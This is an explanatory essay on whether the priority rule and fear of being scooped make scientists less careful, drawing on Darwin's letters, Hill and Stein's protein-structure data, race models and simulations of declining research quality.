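# Does the fear of being scooped make scientists, and AI developers, less careful?

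## What does a scientist lose by coming second?

In most of science, credit for a discovery goes wholly or mostly to whoever publishes it first. Sociologists and economists call this the priority rule. Researchers are scooped when another team working on the same problem publishes before them. Teams that work on the same problem at the same time, each hoping to publish first, are in a priority race. The rule gives people a reason to work hard and to disclose what they find. It may also give them a reason to stop checking too early, since another team could publish while they are still checking. Critics have raised the same worry about companies that develop artificial intelligence and compete to release it first.

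The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained the logic of the rule in 1957. An inventor with a patent can keep others from using a machine, but a scientist who publishes a finding gives it away. On Merton's account, the only property the scientist has left is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in 1994 why this recognition is hard to divide fairly, and Hill and Stein (2025) take up their explanation in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. A team that publishes second cannot prove that it would have reached the result without reading the first team's paper, so scientists fight over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus.

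The complaint that rewarding priority makes scientists careless goes back at least to 1849, when Charles Darwin was classifying barnacles. Zoologists append the name of the first describer to the name of a species, however poor the description. In a letter to Hugh Edwin Strickland of 29 January 1849, Darwin called this practice "the greatest curse to natural History". He wrote that naturalists were dashing off two or three lines on a new species to get their names attached to it, and that as a result every genus of barnacle had half a dozen names and not one careful description of any species. He thought this would not have happened if a naturalist's name had survived only through good work. Strickland, who had helped to draw up the rules of zoological naming, continued to defend them, but he granted in his reply of 31 January that the objection had "much force". In a further letter, printed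 by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin said he had found no rage for naming in mineralogy, because people in that field could claim merit only for doing their work well.

The comparison is suggestive, but barnacles and minerals differ in many other ways, and Darwin judged care only by his own irritation. He felt the incentive too, and hurried *On the Origin of Species* into print after learning that Alfred Russel Wallace had arrived at nearly the same theory of evolution, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025).

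Darwin's complaint also combines the fear that a particular rival will publish the same thing first with the general pressure to publish a lot. His "species-mongers" seem to have suffered mainly from the pressure to publish a lot, since naming a species took them two lines and their reputations grew with the number they had named. A biologist with no competitor in sight may split one study into four papers because a hiring committee counts papers. Another who publishes only once in five years may still rush that paper because a laboratory abroad is working on the same protein. More credit for runners-up would ease the second biologist's worry but wouldn't stop the first from splitting up studies. The argument about scooping concerns the fear of a rival, so evidence about the volume of publication bears on it only indirectly.

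*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses "quality" to mean how well a team carried out its research, regardless of how interesting or important the subject is. Citation counts cannot separate execution from importance. A crude model of a protein that matters in cancer may receive more citations than a superb model of a protein that few people study. Scientists are most likely to race over important subjects, so judging care by citations would make the most competitive work look like the best.

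### How common is the fear?

The oldest figures come from a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974. According to Hill and Stein, nearly two-thirds of the scientists surveyed had been scooped at least once in their careers, and one-third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped on their current work. Hong and Walsh (2009) surveyed experimental biologists decades later, and Hill and Stein interpret the results as evidence that scooping was still common and that scientists still took the threat seriously.

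These numbers are high, but they cover whole careers. A scientist who was scooped on one of her fifty papers counts among Hagstrom's two-thirds, even though her risk on any single project was about 2 percent. The surveys also don't measure what scientists lost by being scooped. Measuring that requires pairs of teams that did the same work at the same time, and a record of what happened to each team afterward.

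### Races that the runners did not know about

Such pairs are hard to find. Two papers on the minimum wage may address the same question but differ in everything else, so neither scoops the other. A beaten team may also drop its project, leaving no paper to count. Hill and Stein avoided both problems by turning to structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins. A project in this field has a definite goal, the shape of a known protein, and 91 percent of the solutions rely on one technique, X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and use the scattered rays to work out a model of the molecule. Journals require researchers to deposit the finished model in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive for such structures, before the paper comes out.

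The archive records when a team deposits its structure, usually around the time it submits its paper, and when the structure becomes public, usually two to six months later and close to publication. Between those dates, nobody outside the team can see the data or learn that the deposit exists. Hill and Stein therefore count team B as scooped by team A if A's structure became public after B deposited its own but before B's became public. This means B cannot have copied A and would probably have been first without A. The archive releases a structure after a year even if the team never publishes, so abandoned projects stay in the count.

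In one close race they describe, a team at Leiden University gathered its data on an enzyme bound to its partner protein in February 2012, seven months ahead of a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine caught up and deposited its structure on March 27, 2013, one week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The two models were nearly identical. Over five years, Irvine's paper in *Science* received 52 citations, and Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* received 39.

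Hill and Stein found 1,611 races of this kind between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5 percent of the 67,297 in the sample. They counted two proteins as the same if their chains of building blocks were at least 50 percent similar. The penalties for coming second are about the same size when only identical chains are compared.

### What the losers lost

Scooped projects were only slightly less likely to be published, by 2.6 percentage points compared with 88 percent for the winners. Being scooped had a larger effect on where the work appeared and how often it was cited. Scooped projects were about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals (a drop of 6 percentage points from 32 percent), and they received 21 percent fewer citations over five years. The loser received about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas economists who model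 research races usually assume that the loser's share is zero.

Editors appear to account for most of the citation gap. Among pairs in which both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser had 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Some scooped papers do appear in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, though 90 percent of those were already under review on the day the rival's structure came out. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations when the two structures became public within a month of each other. When they were about eight months apart, the loser had roughly half as many citations as the winner. Some of that difference may reflect the teams, since weaker projects may also be slower.

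These differences can be read as the effect of losing only if the winner is decided by something close to luck. That is not quite the case, since teams from North America, Europe and the fifty top-ranked universities won somewhat more often than they lost. But the advantage was small. Based on their track records, winners could expect about 6 percent more citations than losers, and adjusting for dozens of team characteristics hardly changed the estimates. The two sides' structures were also about equally good on the archive's technical measures. This similarity in quality supports the estimate of the penalty, but it doesn't show whether racing makes scientists careless, because both teams in a race are under the same pressure to hurry. Testing that requires comparing contested proteins with uncontested ones. Hill and Stein did so in their companion study and found that the structures of contested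 proteins were worse.

Measurement error, on the other hand, may make the estimated penalty too small. In the 99 races for which Hill and Stein (2024) had publication dates for both papers, the order of release matched the order of publication 83 percent of the time (*Online Appendix* to *Scooped!*). If publication confers priority, some of their "losers" were winners, and the true penalty is a little larger than 21 percent.

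The losses extend to later work. In the five years after a race, scooped scientists were about 6 percent less likely than the winners to publish anything linked to the archive. Their later papers received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer for scientists with seven years of publishing or less. Those who kept publishing produced about as many papers as the winners. Over ten years, the effects were smaller and too imprecise to rely on.

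Reputation can also outweigh priority. A well-regarded laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-regarded one received only 46 percent.

### What a beaten team can still do

All of this concerns teams that had finished their work. A team that learns of its defeat earlier can change course, but it is not obvious whether it should hurry or slow down. The appendix by Hill and Stein contains a small model of the choice. Let *m* be the maturation period, the time between starting a project and making the result public. Suppose that the project's value is ln(1 + *m*), so that more time helps but by less and less, and that each unit of time subtracts 0.5 from that value. With no rival, the team should stop when the gain from a little more time, 1/(1 + *m*), falls to 0.5, which happens at *m* = 1. Now suppose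 a rival publishes at the very start, and the remaining credit shrinks with delay, which multiplies ln(1 + *m*) by e^(−0.1*m*). The best stopping time falls to about 0.70, so the team hurries. But the rival's published structure may also make the remaining work easier. If it halves the amount subtracted per unit of time to 0.25, the best stopping time rises to about 1.58, so the team slows down and does more.

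Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a protein structure in the archive when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams beaten after depositing, who faced a one-year limit. They also included more structures in their papers and wrote more often about what the protein does, but still received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners. Teams that gave up at this stage never deposited anything, so the estimates leave out what may be the most damaging way to lose.

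Structural biology may not be typical either. Its problems have one right answer, so a second paper adds less than it would in economics. But it adds more than a second proof of a theorem would, because a second experiment confirms the first.

### What scientists think they would lose

In September 2019 Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 scientists with papers linked to the archive and got 822 responses. They asked each scientist to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. They then asked what would happen to the scientist's own paper if a competitor's had already appeared in *Science*. Being scooped in *Science* is harsher than losing the average race, so Hill and Stein also calculated the actual figures for a comparable subset of races, in which the loser was scooped early and one of the papers appeared in *Science*,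 *Nature* or *Cell*.

| | All races in the archive | Comparable races | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on every line. Multiplying the first line by the third gives a rough expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations based on the respondents' guesses, but about 1 percent based on the comparable races. Hill told Kellogg Insight that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

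Some of the gap may not be due to error. Only 9 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worried about being scooped may have been more likely to respond. Hill and Stein also point out that their rule covers only a narrow kind of overlap, between two structures of nearly the same protein, and a scientist may feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with hers in some other way. But the gap is so wide that neither point seems likely to explain all of it.

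The exaggeration matters because a scientist deciding whether to repeat a measurement acts on the loss she expects, even if the average recorded loss is smaller. If fear drives haste, a 56–44 split of the credit doesn't prove that the priority rule is harmless, since people may be hurrying as though the split were far more lopsided. Some of the haste could then be reduced without changing the rule, by telling scientists how much they actually stand to lose. Hill and Stein hope that their results will have this effect.

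There are two reasons to be cautious about that hope. First, the survey asked about a finished project, but the temptation to skip a check comes earlier, and nobody asked the respondents how they saw the odds at that stage. Second, the reassuring numbers come from a field in which the teams were presumably already hurrying, and the losers typically finished soon after the winners. The penalty grows with the gap. If a scientist read the 21 percent figure, relaxed, and took eight more months over her structure while her rivals kept up their pace, her own loss might well be nearer to half.

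## Why would a rational scientist stop work early when a rival may be close?

Economists who model priority races have concluded that even a scientist who correctly judges the risk and penalty of being scooped will publish sooner than she would without rivals, and that her work will be worse for it. Better figures might correct a scientist who hurries because she overestimates the penalty, but they would not remove this incentive to rush. Hill and Stein developed a version of this argument and then tested it against protein structures.

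### Two decisions

In the model, two scientists have the same idea and neither can see what the other is doing. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, such as the time spent writing a grant proposal or the months spent trying to grow a protein crystal. The more she invests, the better her chance of starting, though each extra dollar or month adds less than the one before. If the attempt fails, she is out of the race. If it succeeds, she decides how long to work before publishing, which is the maturation period *m*.

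The quality of execution, *Q*(*m*), depends only on that time. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises more and more slowly, since early work on a structure removes gross errors and later work might move a few atoms. The importance of the subject is captured separately by the project's potential, *P*, which is the attention a scientist can expect the project to earn, as judged before anyone has done the work. A finished project is worth *P* × *Q*(*m*). The first team to finish receives a share *a* of that value, and the second receives a smaller share *b*. The shares don't have to add up to one, because a second paper can earn citations without taking them from the first. Hill and Stein allow *b* to be above zero because scooped teams keep most of their citations.

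The scientist knows how likely her rival is to have started, but not when. As far as she can tell, the rival is equally likely to have started at any time within Δ years before or after she did, so she never learns whether she is ahead or behind.

### When to stop

A scientist with no rival has only her own impatience to consider. A reward next year is worth less to her than the same reward today, and *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the reward's value. Another month of work is worthwhile as long as quality grows by a larger percentage than the reward's value falls. She therefore stops when *Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r*, where *Q*′ is the rate at which quality improves.

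A possible rival adds another cost of delay. Let *g* be the probability that the rival managed to start. If both plan to work for the same length of time, she wins for certain when there is no rival and half the time when there is one, so her chance of winning is 1 − *g*/2. Working a little longer than planned lowers that chance at a rate of *g*/(2Δ) per year, because the rival's possible finishing dates are spread evenly over 2Δ years. Losing costs her the difference between the two shares, *a* − *b*. To compare this cost with the percentage growth in quality, divide it by the share of credit she can expect on average, which is *b* + (1 − *g*/2)(*a* − *b*). She now stops when

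*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + [*g*(*a* − *b*)/(2Δ)] / [*b* + (1 − *g*/2)(*a* − *b*)].

The left side falls as she works longer, so anything that raises the right side makes her stop earlier. The right side rises when the gap in reward between first and second place is wider, when a rival is more likely to exist, or when the rival probably started at about the same time as she did. If second place were rewarded as well as first, the added term would be zero and she would work for as long as she would without a rival.

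Hill and Stein prove that, when both scientists follow this rule, neither can do better by changing her plan, provided that Δ is not too small. If each scientist were sure that any rival had started on the same day as she did, each would try to publish just before the other, and *m* would shrink toward zero. But a paper with no work in it is worthless, so either scientist would do better to take her time and hope that the other had never started. No single stopping time is stable in that case, and Hill and Stein set it aside.

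### An illustration

How much haste this produces depends on the numbers, and the ones that follow are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose that *Q*(*m*) = 1 − e^(−*m*), so that a team realizes 63 percent of a project's value after one year, 86 percent after two and 95 percent after three. Let the discount rate be 0.1 a year, the chance of a rival 0.8, and Δ one year. With *a* = 1, the stopping condition becomes

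*Q*′/*Q* = 0.1 + 0.4(1 − *b*)/(*b* + 0.6(1 − *b*)).

For this curve, *Q*′/*Q* equals 1/(e^*m* − 1). Setting this equal to the right-hand side, written *k*, gives *m* = ln(1 + 1/*k*) and a quality of 1/(1 + *k*). Without a rival, *k* is 0.1, so *m* is ln 11, or 2.40 years.

| Runner-up's credit, relative to the winner's | Years of work | Quality reached | Loss of value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
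| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | none |
| 79% | 1.83 | 0.84 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.35 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 41% | 1.24 | 0.71 | 12% |
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.57 | 27% |

The 79 percent row corresponds to the citation penalty that Hill and Stein measured, and the 41 percent row to the penalty that scientists expected in their survey. The scientist gives up about seven months of work under the measured penalty and about fourteen under the expected one. On these numbers, accurate information would undo only half of the haste, because the rest is a sensible response to a real penalty.

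The last column compares the value of each finished project, adjusted for when it was completed, regardless of who gets the credit. Stopping seven months early lowers this value by only 2 percent, because the work was improving least in those months and the result arrives sooner. The loss grows quickly as the runner-up's share shrinks. Hill and Stein show that a planner who cared about results but not about who produced them would choose the same stopping time as a scientist with no rival, so stopping any earlier counts as a loss. However, a race can also lead a second team to confirm the first team's result, and their planner gives no weight to that.

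In the last row of the table, a scientist who ignored the race and worked the full 2.40 years would get less than half of what she gets by hurrying. A rival who is probably close shortens the work more than one who is just as likely to exist but could be years away. In the row where the runner-up gets half as much credit, she spends 0.98 years on the work if the rival must have started within six months of her, 1.35 years if within a year, and 1.69 years if within two years.

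### Why importance makes it worse

The project's potential, *P*, does not appear in the stopping condition. Doubling the importance of a protein doubles both what another month of work would add and what the scientist would lose by coming second, so the two effects cancel. If the chance of a rival were the same, she would spend the same amount of time on a famous protein as on an obscure one.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist and her rival both invest more in trying to start a project that has more potential, so a race is more likely. When a rival is more likely to enter, scientists spend less time on the project and its quality falls. They therefore finish the projects with the highest potential fastest and execute them worst.

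The middle proposition, that more important projects draw more investment, is the least obvious, because a crowded race is also less attractive to join. Hill and Stein prove by contradiction that crowding can reduce the appeal of an important project but cannot reverse it. If the more important of two projects drew no more investment than the other, it would be no more contested, and by the first proposition scientists would take at least as much time and care over it. It would then be at least as well executed, no riskier and more valuable, so scientists would want to invest more in it, which contradicts the assumption.

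In the illustration, the runner-up's credit is again half the winner's. An obscure protein has a 20 percent chance of attracting a rival, and a famous one has an 80 percent chance. The scientist spends 2.02 years on the obscure protein and reaches a quality of 0.87, but spends only 1.35 years on the famous one and reaches 0.74.

This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that value is *P* times *Q*, so a 10 percent improvement in quality always raises the reward by 10 percent, whatever the subject. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015) let the reward rise more steeply in *Researcher's Dilemma*, the model from which Hill and Stein took the idea of a maturation period. If papers in leading journals earn a disproportionate share of the profession's rewards and take long preparation, researchers become more willing to risk being scooped and wait longer. Suppose leading journals would accept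 only an excellent structure of a famous protein but would accept middling structures of obscure ones on their merits. A protein's importance would then attract rivals and also make the last months of work more valuable, and we could not tell from the model alone which effect was stronger. The third proposition is a good hypothesis, but it needs to be tested with data.

### What if rivals could see each other?

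In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, breakthroughs arrive at random, each researcher keeps hers secret, and the loser gets nothing. The model is also meant for companies, such as a software company deciding whether to launch an application at once or first make sure it is free of bugs, or a drug company deciding how many tests to run before submitting a new drug. In the simplest case, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, and the researcher stops when *Q*′/*Q* = *r* + λ. This has the same form as Hill and Stein's condition, with λ in place of their longer term.

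That rate rises in proportion to the number of rivals. With the quality curve from the illustration, a discount rate of 0.1 and an arrival rate of 0.3 a year for each rival, a researcher with one rival works for 1.25 years and reaches a quality of 0.71. With three rivals, she stops after 0.69 years at a quality of 0.50. By the same reasoning, anything that helps everyone have ideas more often can make those ideas less finished when they appear, because each researcher has more reason to think someone else is already working on hers.

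Secrecy makes scientists hurry because they can't tell whether a rival is close, but Bobtcheff and colleagues find that it also restrains them. If two researchers each knew that the other had just had the same breakthrough, each would want to publish a moment before the other, and the time they spent developing the idea would fall to zero. A researcher who doesn't know whether she has a rival can wait a little. Secrecy also causes scientists with no competitor to hurry (one in five of those who start a project in the illustration). Openness would let them take their time, but it could make the race worse for scientists who do have a competitor.

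Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*, study a different way of stopping too early. Their researchers run one experiment after another, rather than polishing a known result, and don't know whether a breakthrough is possible. At any point they can stop and publish their best finding so far, and whoever stops first takes all the credit. A researcher who stops early in this model publishes something true but minor and gives up the search for something better.

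Rivalry shortens the search even when each researcher can see all of the other's results. In the case Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues use for their diagrams, a breakthrough is worth eight times as much as a minor finding, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10 percent. When those values are put into their stopping conditions, two researchers who share the credit should continue as long as the next round has at least a 1.6 percent chance of producing a breakthrough, whereas two rivals who each hold a minor finding will give up once that chance falls below about 17 percent. The rivals stop sooner because a researcher who stops now can take the full prize for the minor finding, while one who waits has at best an even chance of winning whatever the next round produces.

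Whether sharing results makes scientists stop earlier or later depends on the kind of research. Earlier work by Hopenhayn and Squintani found that secrecy prolongs research by softening the fear of being beaten. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find the same when experiments usually work and a breakthrough is probably possible. But when breakthroughs are rare and doubtful and most experiments fail, they find that sharing prolongs the search. A researcher with one disappointing result may quit at once if she cannot see her rival's results. If she can see that the rival has found nothing yet, she has reason to go on, and both stop only when both have been disappointed. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues think this description fits much of science, and they take it as support for calls to share results more freely.

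Secrecy can also slow a race down. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, in *Negative Results in Science*, consider rivals who receive private evidence on whether a risky project is any good. If nobody else has moved, the others may have seen bad news, and whoever goes first may be pursuing a project that rivals had good reason to avoid. Each competitor therefore gathers more evidence before acting, and the more likely the evidence is to be private, the later they act. This worry hardly arises for scientists working out a protein's structure, since the protein certainly has one, but it would arise for a surprising claim that may be false. Together, these models give no general reason to think that making progress visible would restore care.

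### Haste with nobody behind you

Heesen (2018) leaves the rival out of *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had praised science's reward system for working like an invisible hand, because scientists seeking credit spread themselves usefully over different methods. Heesen accepts much of that work but argues that credit guides scientists less well when they decide how much research to do before publishing.

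The scientist in Heesen's model wants as much credit as possible per unit of time. Before starting a study, she chooses *p*, the probability that its result will hold up among her colleagues, and she works until she reaches that level of confidence. The more certain she wants to be, the fewer studies she can finish. In his example, she completes 1 − *p*² studies per unit of time. If reviewers accepted every sound paper and rejected every unsound one, her credit per unit of time would be proportional to *p*(1 − *p*²), which is highest at about *p* = 0.58. A colleague who chose *p* = 0.9 would earn less than half as much credit in the same time.

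That figure alone does not show a problem, because time matters to everyone else too, and readers might be content with the same choice if unsound papers were never published. The problem arises because reviewers have to judge quickly whether a result will hold up for years, and they miss some errors. Authors often get credit for the papers that contain those errors. Heesen notes that other scientists keep citing papers as though they were accurate after failed replications and even formal retractions.

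Suppose that an unsound study earns its author on average a quarter of the credit of a sound one, after allowing for the unsound ones that reviewers catch. On Heesen's curve, her best choice falls to 0.48. If the same study did harm equal to a quarter of a sound study's value, readers would want her to aim for 0.65. The quarter is invented, but the gap comes from rewarding authors for mistakes that harm other people. Heesen concludes that no reward system close to the present one would close it completely. The remedies usually proposed, such as publishing null results and requiring researchers to register their analyses in advance, address practices that his model leaves out, so they cannot be enough to close the gap.

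Heesen suggests that the behavior he models may help explain the poor record of replication. Researchers in one large project could reproduce fewer than 40 percent of the prominent psychology results they tested, but he points out that a low rate might only show that there are few true discoveries to make. His model is useful here mainly as a warning that hasty work in a competitive field may come from the general pressure to publish rather than the fear of being scooped. To show that competition caused the haste, researchers would have to find more of it where a rival is more likely.

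### Would it help to punish errors?

In Hill and Stein's model, everyone can see the quality of a structure, so scientists gain nothing by passing off bad work as good. A scientist who reaches a quality of 0.74 gets credit for 0.74. She hurries anyway, because lowering the risk of being scooped is worth more to her than the improvement she gives up. Catching every error would therefore not stop scientists from hurrying if the penalty stayed in proportion to the fault.

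A disproportionate penalty for lower quality would keep the scientist working longer than a proportional one. Suppose credit rose with the square of quality, so that a structure half as good earned a quarter as much. In the illustration, if the runner-up got half the winner's credit, the scientist would work for 1.90 years instead of 1.35 and reach a quality of 0.85 instead of 0.74. A scientist with no rival would also work longer than under the proportional rule and would reach 0.95, so the race would still lower quality.

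Someone has to check the work to find errors in time, but the priority rule rewards whoever is first, and the checker is by definition second. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues against Kitcher and Strevens that the rule systematically discourages replication, and that their favorable view of it depends on strong assumptions about how replicable findings are. The rule thus tempts the first team to hurry and also weakens the penalty for errors, which might have held the team back.

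Better screening can even delay publication. Bobtcheff and colleagues consider researchers whose papers spend less time in review if they arrive well prepared. If referees and editors become better at improving papers after submission, authors gain less by doing that work themselves, so they submit earlier. When new ideas are also becoming more frequent, submissions can get so much rougher that the whole process from breakthrough to publication takes longer.

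### Does time always buy quality?

All of these results except those of Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues depend on work getting better the longer it takes. Hill and Stein make quality a fixed function of the maturation period, so once their scientist has started, she can finish sooner only by doing less. A real laboratory can also finish sooner by putting another postdoc on the project or keeping its members from drifting to other work. Economists have long argued that contests encourage this kind of effort. If a threatened team does in ten months what a relaxed one does in fifteen, the maturation period is shorter, but quality need not be lower.

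Bobtcheff and colleagues also extend their model to let the technology for developing ideas improve over time, so a researcher who has her breakthrough later can spend less time on it and still produce better work. They also find that the more able of two competitors lets her ideas mature for longer. The slower paper may therefore come from the stronger laboratory, and part of its higher quality would then reflect the laboratory's ability.

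For both reasons, a short project is weak evidence of carelessness. To show that fear of a rival lowers quality, researchers need to measure quality as well as how long a team took, and compare teams of similar ability working on problems of similar difficulty. In all the models, scientists also deliberately choose how much to rush, but careless methods might spread because people copy successful colleagues.

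## Can careless methods spread even if nobody chooses them?

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist thinks about her rival and decides to stop early. Careless methods can also spread among scientists who never make that calculation. A doctoral student usually tests about as many volunteers per experiment as her supervisor does, and if she later runs a laboratory, her own students will probably do the same. If small experiments yield more papers, and papers win jobs, the laboratories that run small experiments will train more of the next professors. The typical experiment will then shrink, even though every scientist believes she is following good practice.

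Researchers who study this process call it cultural evolution. According to *Cultural Evolution of Science* (2022), scientific habits suit this kind of analysis because scientists reliably pass them on by teaching and imitation, and some habits bring more success than others. The process doesn't need anyone to act strategically. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, argue that it needs only two conditions: jobs are scarce, and getting one depends on measures that careless work can inflate, such as the number of papers.

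### Honest laboratories that get worse

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated how careless methods could spread among 100 laboratories without anyone choosing them. Nobody in the simulation cheats or changes methods in response to incentives. No laboratory can be scooped either, so any decline in care comes from the pressure to publish rather than the priority rule.

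The laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A laboratory's power, *W*, is the probability that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Statistical power normally describes a single test, but here it covers everything a laboratory does to find an effect, including looking at the data in several ways. A laboratory could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then be wrong about all the false ones. Avoiding those errors takes effort, *e*, which runs from 1 to 100. Smaldino and McElreath set the false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, at

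α = *W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*].

All laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. At the same power, the rate is 20 percent at an effort of 15 and 67 percent at an effort of 1. Effort also takes time, so laboratories that put in more effort start new studies less often. In each round, a laboratory with effort *e* starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, which is about 63 percent at an effort of 75 and 100 percent at an effort of 1.

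Journals in the simulation accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Under these rules, a laboratory with an effort level of 75 publishes about 0.08 papers per round, of which 36 percent are false. A laboratory with an effort level of 1 publishes 0.68, nearly nine times as many, and 88 percent of them are false. Speed explains only a small part of the difference in output. The careless laboratory runs 1.6 times as many studies, but each study is more than five times as likely to produce a publishable result.

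At the end of each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest, then picks ten more and lets the one with the most accumulated credit found a successor. The successor inherits its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power vary, both power and the false-positive rate climbed to 100 percent, so every study reported a positive result. They consider this unrealistic because no field would tolerate it. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries increased.

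Replication did not stop the decline in effort. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a paper if someone else failed to replicate it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell nearly to its minimum, only more slowly. Careless laboratories could do worse on average than careful ones, but a few always escaped detection by luck, and those few had the highest scores. The highest scorer in each group of ten produced a successor, so the lucky careless laboratories left the most successors.

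### Half the sample

The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model become careless by producing more false positives. A laboratory can also do harm by running studies that are too small, even if it keeps its false-positive rate at the conventional 5 percent. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, that each true one produces a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, and that journals publish only positive results. A standard test with 64 people in each group has a power of about 80 percent. The table compares three ways of using the same total number of volunteers.

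| People per group | Power | Studies | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80% | 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 32 | 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 16 | 28% | 4,000 | 112 | 180 | 38% |

Halving the sample lowers the share of positive findings that are true from 64 to 53 percent, and halving it again lowers the share to 38 percent. This happens because a true hypothesis becomes much more likely to fail the test, while a false one still has a 5 percent chance of passing. But the first halving also raises the number of publishable results from 125 to 190, so a laboratory that halves its samples publishes more than its neighbor without recruiting more volunteers.

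The small studies also find more true effects, 100 instead of 80, provided that there are enough equally plausible hypotheses to test. If sorting true findings from false ones took little work, a field might reasonably prefer many small studies. But the extra 20 true findings come with 45 extra false ones, and telling them apart takes further work that earns little credit. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) cites another model with a similar result. In that model, researchers who maximize their career success run studies with 10 to 40 percent power, and half of the studies they publish reach wrong conclusions.

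### Adding a rival

Leonid Tiokhin's *Improving the Reliability and Generalizability of Scientific Research* (2018) introduced the priority rule into a model of this kind. It simulated 100 scientists who differ only in how many observations they collect in each of two groups before comparing them. The starting sample sizes range from 2 to 1,000 per group. Each observation takes one unit of time to collect, and every study has a fixed delay before collection begins. The true effect size varies from question to question and averages about a third of a standard deviation.

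A scientist who gets a statistically significant result earns a point and moves to a new question. If her result is not significant, she throws the data away and starts again. In the version with priority, two, four or eight scientists work on the same question. The first to get a significant result takes the point, and the others abandon their data. Scientists who finish at the same moment with significant results split the point. When their careers end, a new generation replaces them. The more points a scientist has earned, the more likely the newcomers are to inherit her sample size, with a small random change. Tiokhin ran the simulation for 200 generations.

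With any positive start-up cost, scientists who faced rivals ended up with substantially smaller samples and lower power than scientists who worked alone, and their samples shrank further as the number of rivals grew. Tiokhin explains the result using an example with an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation and no start-up cost. A scientist who collects 150 observations per group has 41 percent power. A rival who collects 50 has only 17 percent power, but he can finish two studies before she finishes one, which gives him a 31 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If she has seven such rivals, there is a 93 percent chance that somebody scoops her before she has analyzed anything.

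A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. It assumes a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, where *s* is the sample per group, *c* is the start-up time and *W* is the statistical power. A scientist with no rivals earns the most points per unit of time by choosing the sample that maximizes *W*/(*s* + *c*). If rivals' successes arrive at random at a combined rate λ, and each one forces her to start a new question, she does best by maximizing *W*/(e^(λ(*s* + *c*)) − 1), which favors shorter studies. If every rival reasons the same way, the best samples are as follows. The percentages in brackets are the power and the share of positive findings that are true, if one hypothesis in ten is true.

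| Rivals | Start-up cost of 100 | Start-up cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 (72%, 62%) | 202 (85%, 65%) |
| One | 118 (63%, 58%) | 175 (80%, 64%) |
| Seven | 75 (45%, 50%) | 130 (68%, 60%) |

On these numbers, a single rival shrinks the sample modestly, while seven rivals cut it nearly in half when start-up costs are low. Reliability falls less than sample size does, because large samples have more statistical power than necessary.

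Tiokhin's 2018 model could not show whether competition changed the proportion of true to false findings. He developed it further with Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. In the new version, rewarding priority again led to smaller samples, which made the findings less reliable.

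### Delay as a remedy

The second column of the table illustrates Tiokhin's less expected finding, that making studies slower to start can improve them. In his example, the effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, and a study's power is 11 percent with 100 observations per group and 23 percent with 300. If studies can start at once, a scientist can run three small ones in the time a large one takes, with a 30 percent chance of at least one success. A start-up delay of 300 units of time removes this advantage because it applies to every study. Two small studies then take 800 units and have a 21 percent chance of at least one success, while one large study takes 600 and has a 23 percent chance.

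Some reforms already impose such delays. Preregistration requires scientists to write down their hypotheses and analyses before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal reviews that plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Tiokhin suggests that the extra time, which scientists tend to regard as a nuisance, may be part of what makes these reforms work. But delays also led the simulated scientists to complete fewer studies and publish fewer positive results.

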